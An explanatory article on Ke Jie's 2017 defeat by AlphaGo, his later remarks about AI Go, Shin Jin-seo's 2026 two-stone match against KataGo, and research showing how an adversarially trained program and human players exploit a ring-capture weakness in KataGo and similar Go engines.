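DeepMind announced on the last day that AlphaGo would play no more matches. Hassabis and Silver called the Wuzhen games the highest possible pinnacle for AlphaGo as a competitive program, and said the research team would turn to general algorithms that might help scientists with problems such as disease and energy use. They promised a final paper, 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and a teaching tool on which Ke would be the first collaborator. The Chinese Go association gave AlphaGo an honorary professional rank of ninth dan (Reuters, *Google's AlphaGo beats Chinese Go master with third straight win*, 2017).

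The program that Ke called a god of Go was probably no longer DeepMind's best. Nature had received the paper on AlphaGo Zero, the program's stronger successor, on 7 April, more than six weeks before the first game.

### The result and the forecasts

If Ke's chance was the same in every game, the three estimates discussed so far give very different odds of a 0–3 loss:

| Estimate | Ke's chance per game | Chance of a 0–3 loss |
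|---|---|---|
| Ke in March 2016, about AlphaGo Lee | 60% | 6.4% |
| Gu Li before the Wuzhen match | about 3.5% | 90% |
| DeepMind's ratings, if Ke was as strong as AlphaGo Lee | 0.16% | 99.5% |

The score was about 14 times more likely on Gu Li's estimate than on Ke's. It barely helps in choosing between Gu Li's estimate and DeepMind's, since a clean sweep was the expected result under both. Three games alone are too few to settle much. On Ke's estimate, the probability of losing all three was 6.4 percent, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. If the three online losses are included, the probability of six straight defeats for a player with a 60 percent chance of winning each game is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4 percent.

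But Ke's 60 percent estimate was about AlphaGo Lee, the version that was playing Lee Sedol in March 2016. He never played that version, and all six of his losses were to Master.

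## What Ke has said about AI Go since his defeat, 2017 to 2026

### From Wuzhen to 2022

After Wuzhen, Ke went back to playing people and wrote on Weibo that it was relaxed and enjoyable by comparison. He had been studying AlphaGo's games since the start of the year, and that summer he won more than 20 games in a row. The study probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much because he was already the world's top-ranked player.

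After DeepMind published its AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017, Ke wrote on Weibo that a purely self-taught AlphaGo was the strongest and that humans were superfluous to its progress. DeepMind no longer needed anyone's games, so his earlier worry about being copied was moot.

Ke broke his promise to stop playing AI. In January 2018 he took two handicap stones against FineArt, the Tencent program he had once beaten with mirror Go, and resigned after 77 moves.

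In a 2022 webinar for students of Hong Kong's Baptist University, Ke said of his early confidence, "That was very naive of me," and added that he had no confidence of winning a rematch, according to the South China Morning Post. The newspaper gave his age as 26, which fits 2022 only by the traditional Chinese count, in which a newborn is already one. By the Western count he turned 26 in August 2023, so the webinar may have been later.

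Ke recalled in the webinar that he had thought AI could beat Lee Sedol "but not me". This matches his March 2016 post but leaves out the 60 percent estimate he gave a day later. The newspaper also wrote that he dismissed the threat from AI until he lost in 2017, although the online games against Master had already changed his mind. Both accounts make his change of view look more sudden than it was.

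By then professionals trained with AI every day. Ke compared this to preparing for an exam, because players tried to memorise the program's "model answers" for each position. He joked that his poor memory gave him no advantage. He advised students to learn from human teachers as well as programs, and warned that top players might lose their style and creativity if they only memorised.

Ke has also said that he would have little confidence against AlphaGo even with three handicap stones. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article by a business-news account on the Chinese portal Ifeng, quoted this remark without a date. The remark is more pessimistic than DeepMind's measurements would suggest, which put Master three stones ahead of AlphaGo Lee. If Ke was as strong as AlphaGo Lee and that gap held against people, a three-stone game against Master would have been roughly even.

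### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo, July 2026

A match in Seoul in July 2026 gave a better idea of how many handicap stones a top human needs. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones in each of three games against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a lesson on a Go teaching site, explains that he needed a handicap because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

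The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. The rules let Shin resign only if he was at least 30 points behind on the board or had lost a large group.

Neither 羊城晚报 nor the Chinese news site that reported the final result gives the komi. Shin won the last game by eleven and a half points, and the count on the board is always a whole number, so White must have received a komi that included a half point. Handicap games normally use a komi of just half a point, to prevent draws.

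Shin had little reason for optimism. He told reporters that in training he had never beaten AI with a two-stone handicap, only with three. KataGo is also less likely than AlphaGo to give up points needlessly, because it takes into account the expected score as well as the chance of winning.

On 17 July KataGo played an unusual third move. Shin said afterwards that all his preparation had come to nothing and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. He made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead shrank. At move 90 he played a slightly wrong push and then had to try to capture a white group in the centre. Hong Min-pyo, the head coach of the Korean national team, said during the game that it was now almost impossible for Shin to win. 이 (2026) reported in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that Shin resigned after 245 moves.

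Shin won the second game. In the third, on 21 July, he avoided fighting and concentrated on secure territory. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, put his starting lead at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99 percent. If the starting lead and final margin both include komi, KataGo recovered only seven points during the game.

Before the match, most people in Korean Go thought a single win for Shin would be a success. The newspaper Chosun Ilbo considered his two wins significant because KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals at the same handicap. But with only three games, the 95 percent confidence interval for Shin's chance of winning a game under these conditions runs from about 9 to 99 percent. His results suggest that the best human can compete with two stones and far more thinking time, but they give no reason to think that he could win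 an even game.

Several years before Shin's win, an amateur beat KataGo without a handicap, using a very different method. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) wrongly credited Shin as the first human to defeat it.

### What Ke said in August 2026

Ke discussed that method a month after Shin's match. His form had recovered by then. On 30 July he won a tournament for eight Chinese world champions, and 羊城晚报 reported that, according to insiders, he had overcome his resistance to AI and was training with several programs.

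In a livestream in August, Ke said that the best Go programs could now more or less be beaten because people had found their weakness, and that the way to win was to "play dumb". He explained that researchers had set a very weak AI against a strong one and that humans had then learned to play the same way. They played chaotic moves, and the program followed passively and slowly collapsed. This worked even when the human gave the AI nine handicap stones. Ke acknowledged that this was not a very elevated way to win and that it relied on a bug rather than superior strength. He said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug when he played it.

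The discovery shook him. He had called AlphaGo a god of Go in 2017, but now he asked whether AI was really all-powerful and God. This account comes from a 三言财经 article that Ifeng hosts as a user upload, so Ke's exact wording is less certain than in his newspaper interviews.

### How the method works

The research that Ke described closely resembles *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues first published in November 2022. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could feed any position into that network but had no access to the network's internal settings.

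The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules in use. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, but stopped working once KataGo looked even a short way ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker.

The second attacker found an adversarial strategy that was much harder to stop. It works in these steps:

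1. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring.
2. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, usually leaving gaps that a competent player would use to escape.
3. It makes the capture certain before KataGo defends, and it secures enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game.

Ke's description of a program slowly worn down is misleading. KataGo's network usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring, a huge group of stones.

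The strategy also works against deep search. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined while choosing a move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is well beyond the best humans, it lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, where a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. The researchers also took five positions from lost games and gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move, and it chose a losing move every time.

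The attacking program plays Go at a beginner's level. It ranked at about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, and a novice among the researchers beat it. Ordinary amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. The results between Zen and the two AlphaGo variants were circular in the same way.

Ke was thus right that a very weak program can beat a very strong one, but chaotic play alone achieves little. The researchers also tried random moves, moves along the edge of the board and a form of mirror Go, and none worked well once KataGo searched four or more positions per move. The successful strategy requires a particular shape and careful timing.

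### Nine stones

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available there.

Pelrine then gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones and won each time. With nine stones, a professional would normally beat any opponent, human or machine. Ke's claim about nine stones is therefore correct, at least for one strong program on a public server. The study does not report a long series at that handicap, so it does not show how often the method would succeed.

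It also takes more skill than "playing dumb" suggests. In one of Pelrine's games against KataGo, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122, but KataGo resigned only after move 210. He had to prevent the ring from escaping while keeping the rest of the board under control. Ke, a far stronger player than Pelrine, could presumably learn to do this.

### Later defences

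KataGo's developers reacted within weeks. In December 2022, they began starting some of its training games, 0.08 percent at first, with the trap already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when the researchers trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's own defence, which by then included more of these positions, failed against newly trained attackers. One of these attackers also found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position.

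For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had already met but still lost to new ones. The shapes it misplayed looked only slightly different to people and were no harder for them to handle.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the type of network KataGo used, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. David Wu, KataGo's lead developer, had suggested that convolutional networks evaluate whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on large rings. The new program won two of three games against professionals but fell into the same trap. The researchers therefore suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program rarely meets an opponent unlike itself.

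| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no special defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

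The figures support Ke's statement that the best programs can be beaten, although the newest network in the table is from May 2024, more than two years before his livestream. They come from different attackers, so the rows do not form a trend. The defences made attacks harder and require more computation. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but in 4 percent at 4,096.

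### Would it have worked against AlphaGo?

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so nobody outside the company can try the method on it. The best evidence comes from similar programs. The KataGo attacker, with no further training, won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, a program from Facebook. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs. People using the strategy by hand have also beaten ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, the program that beat Ke in 2018 after giving him a two-stone handicap. Tseng and colleagues report that the strategy also works against Golaxy, another Chinese program.

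DeepMind researchers tested a program more closely related to AlphaGo. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained a program to exploit a new copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. They wanted to estimate AlphaZero's exploitability, which is how much worse a player does against the most damaging opponent than perfect play would. Ratings don't measure this, because they depend on which opponents a player has faced. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the exploiting program won 90 percent of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero used 800 visits. With 800 visits, AlphaZero was probably at least as strong as a top-200 professional, but it was much weaker than with the amount of search it used in matches.

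Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability differs from playing strength. A chess program with one losing line is a far better player than one that always resigns, although an opponent that exploits weaknesses perfectly would beat both every time. Master could therefore have been much stronger than Ke in normal play and still have lost to him through a trap.

DeepMind knew that its program had gaps in its knowledge. In an interview reproduced by the site techyes, Hassabis said that programmers could not simply fix the weaknesses Lee had exposed, as they could a bug. According to the article, DeepMind also could not rely on self-play alone to close these gaps. DeepMind fixed the weakness from game four before the match with Ke, but later work on KataGo suggests that this would not have protected Master from a different trap.

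All this makes it likely that Master had some exploitable weakness, perhaps the same one, but it does not show that Ke would "certainly" have won. Master's training differed from KataGo's, since its earliest predecessors learned from human games, and even versions of KataGo have different weaknesses. An attacker trained against a late version did badly against an early one. Ke would have had three games to find the right variation, without a copy of Master to practise on.

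His chance would have depended mainly on how well the method carried over. If he had matched Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games, his chance of winning at least one of the three would have been

1 − (1/15)³ ≈ 99.97%

With a 5 percent chance per game, close to what the untrained attacker managed against Leela Zero and ELF, it would have been

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Nothing published about Master narrows this range much. Ke would also have had to know about the trap. He had spent a week preparing his "one last move" for Master in January 2017, but Wang and colleagues needed the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor to train the attacker that found the trap. They knew of nobody who had exploited it before, although professionals and enthusiasts had been playing against KataGo since 2019.
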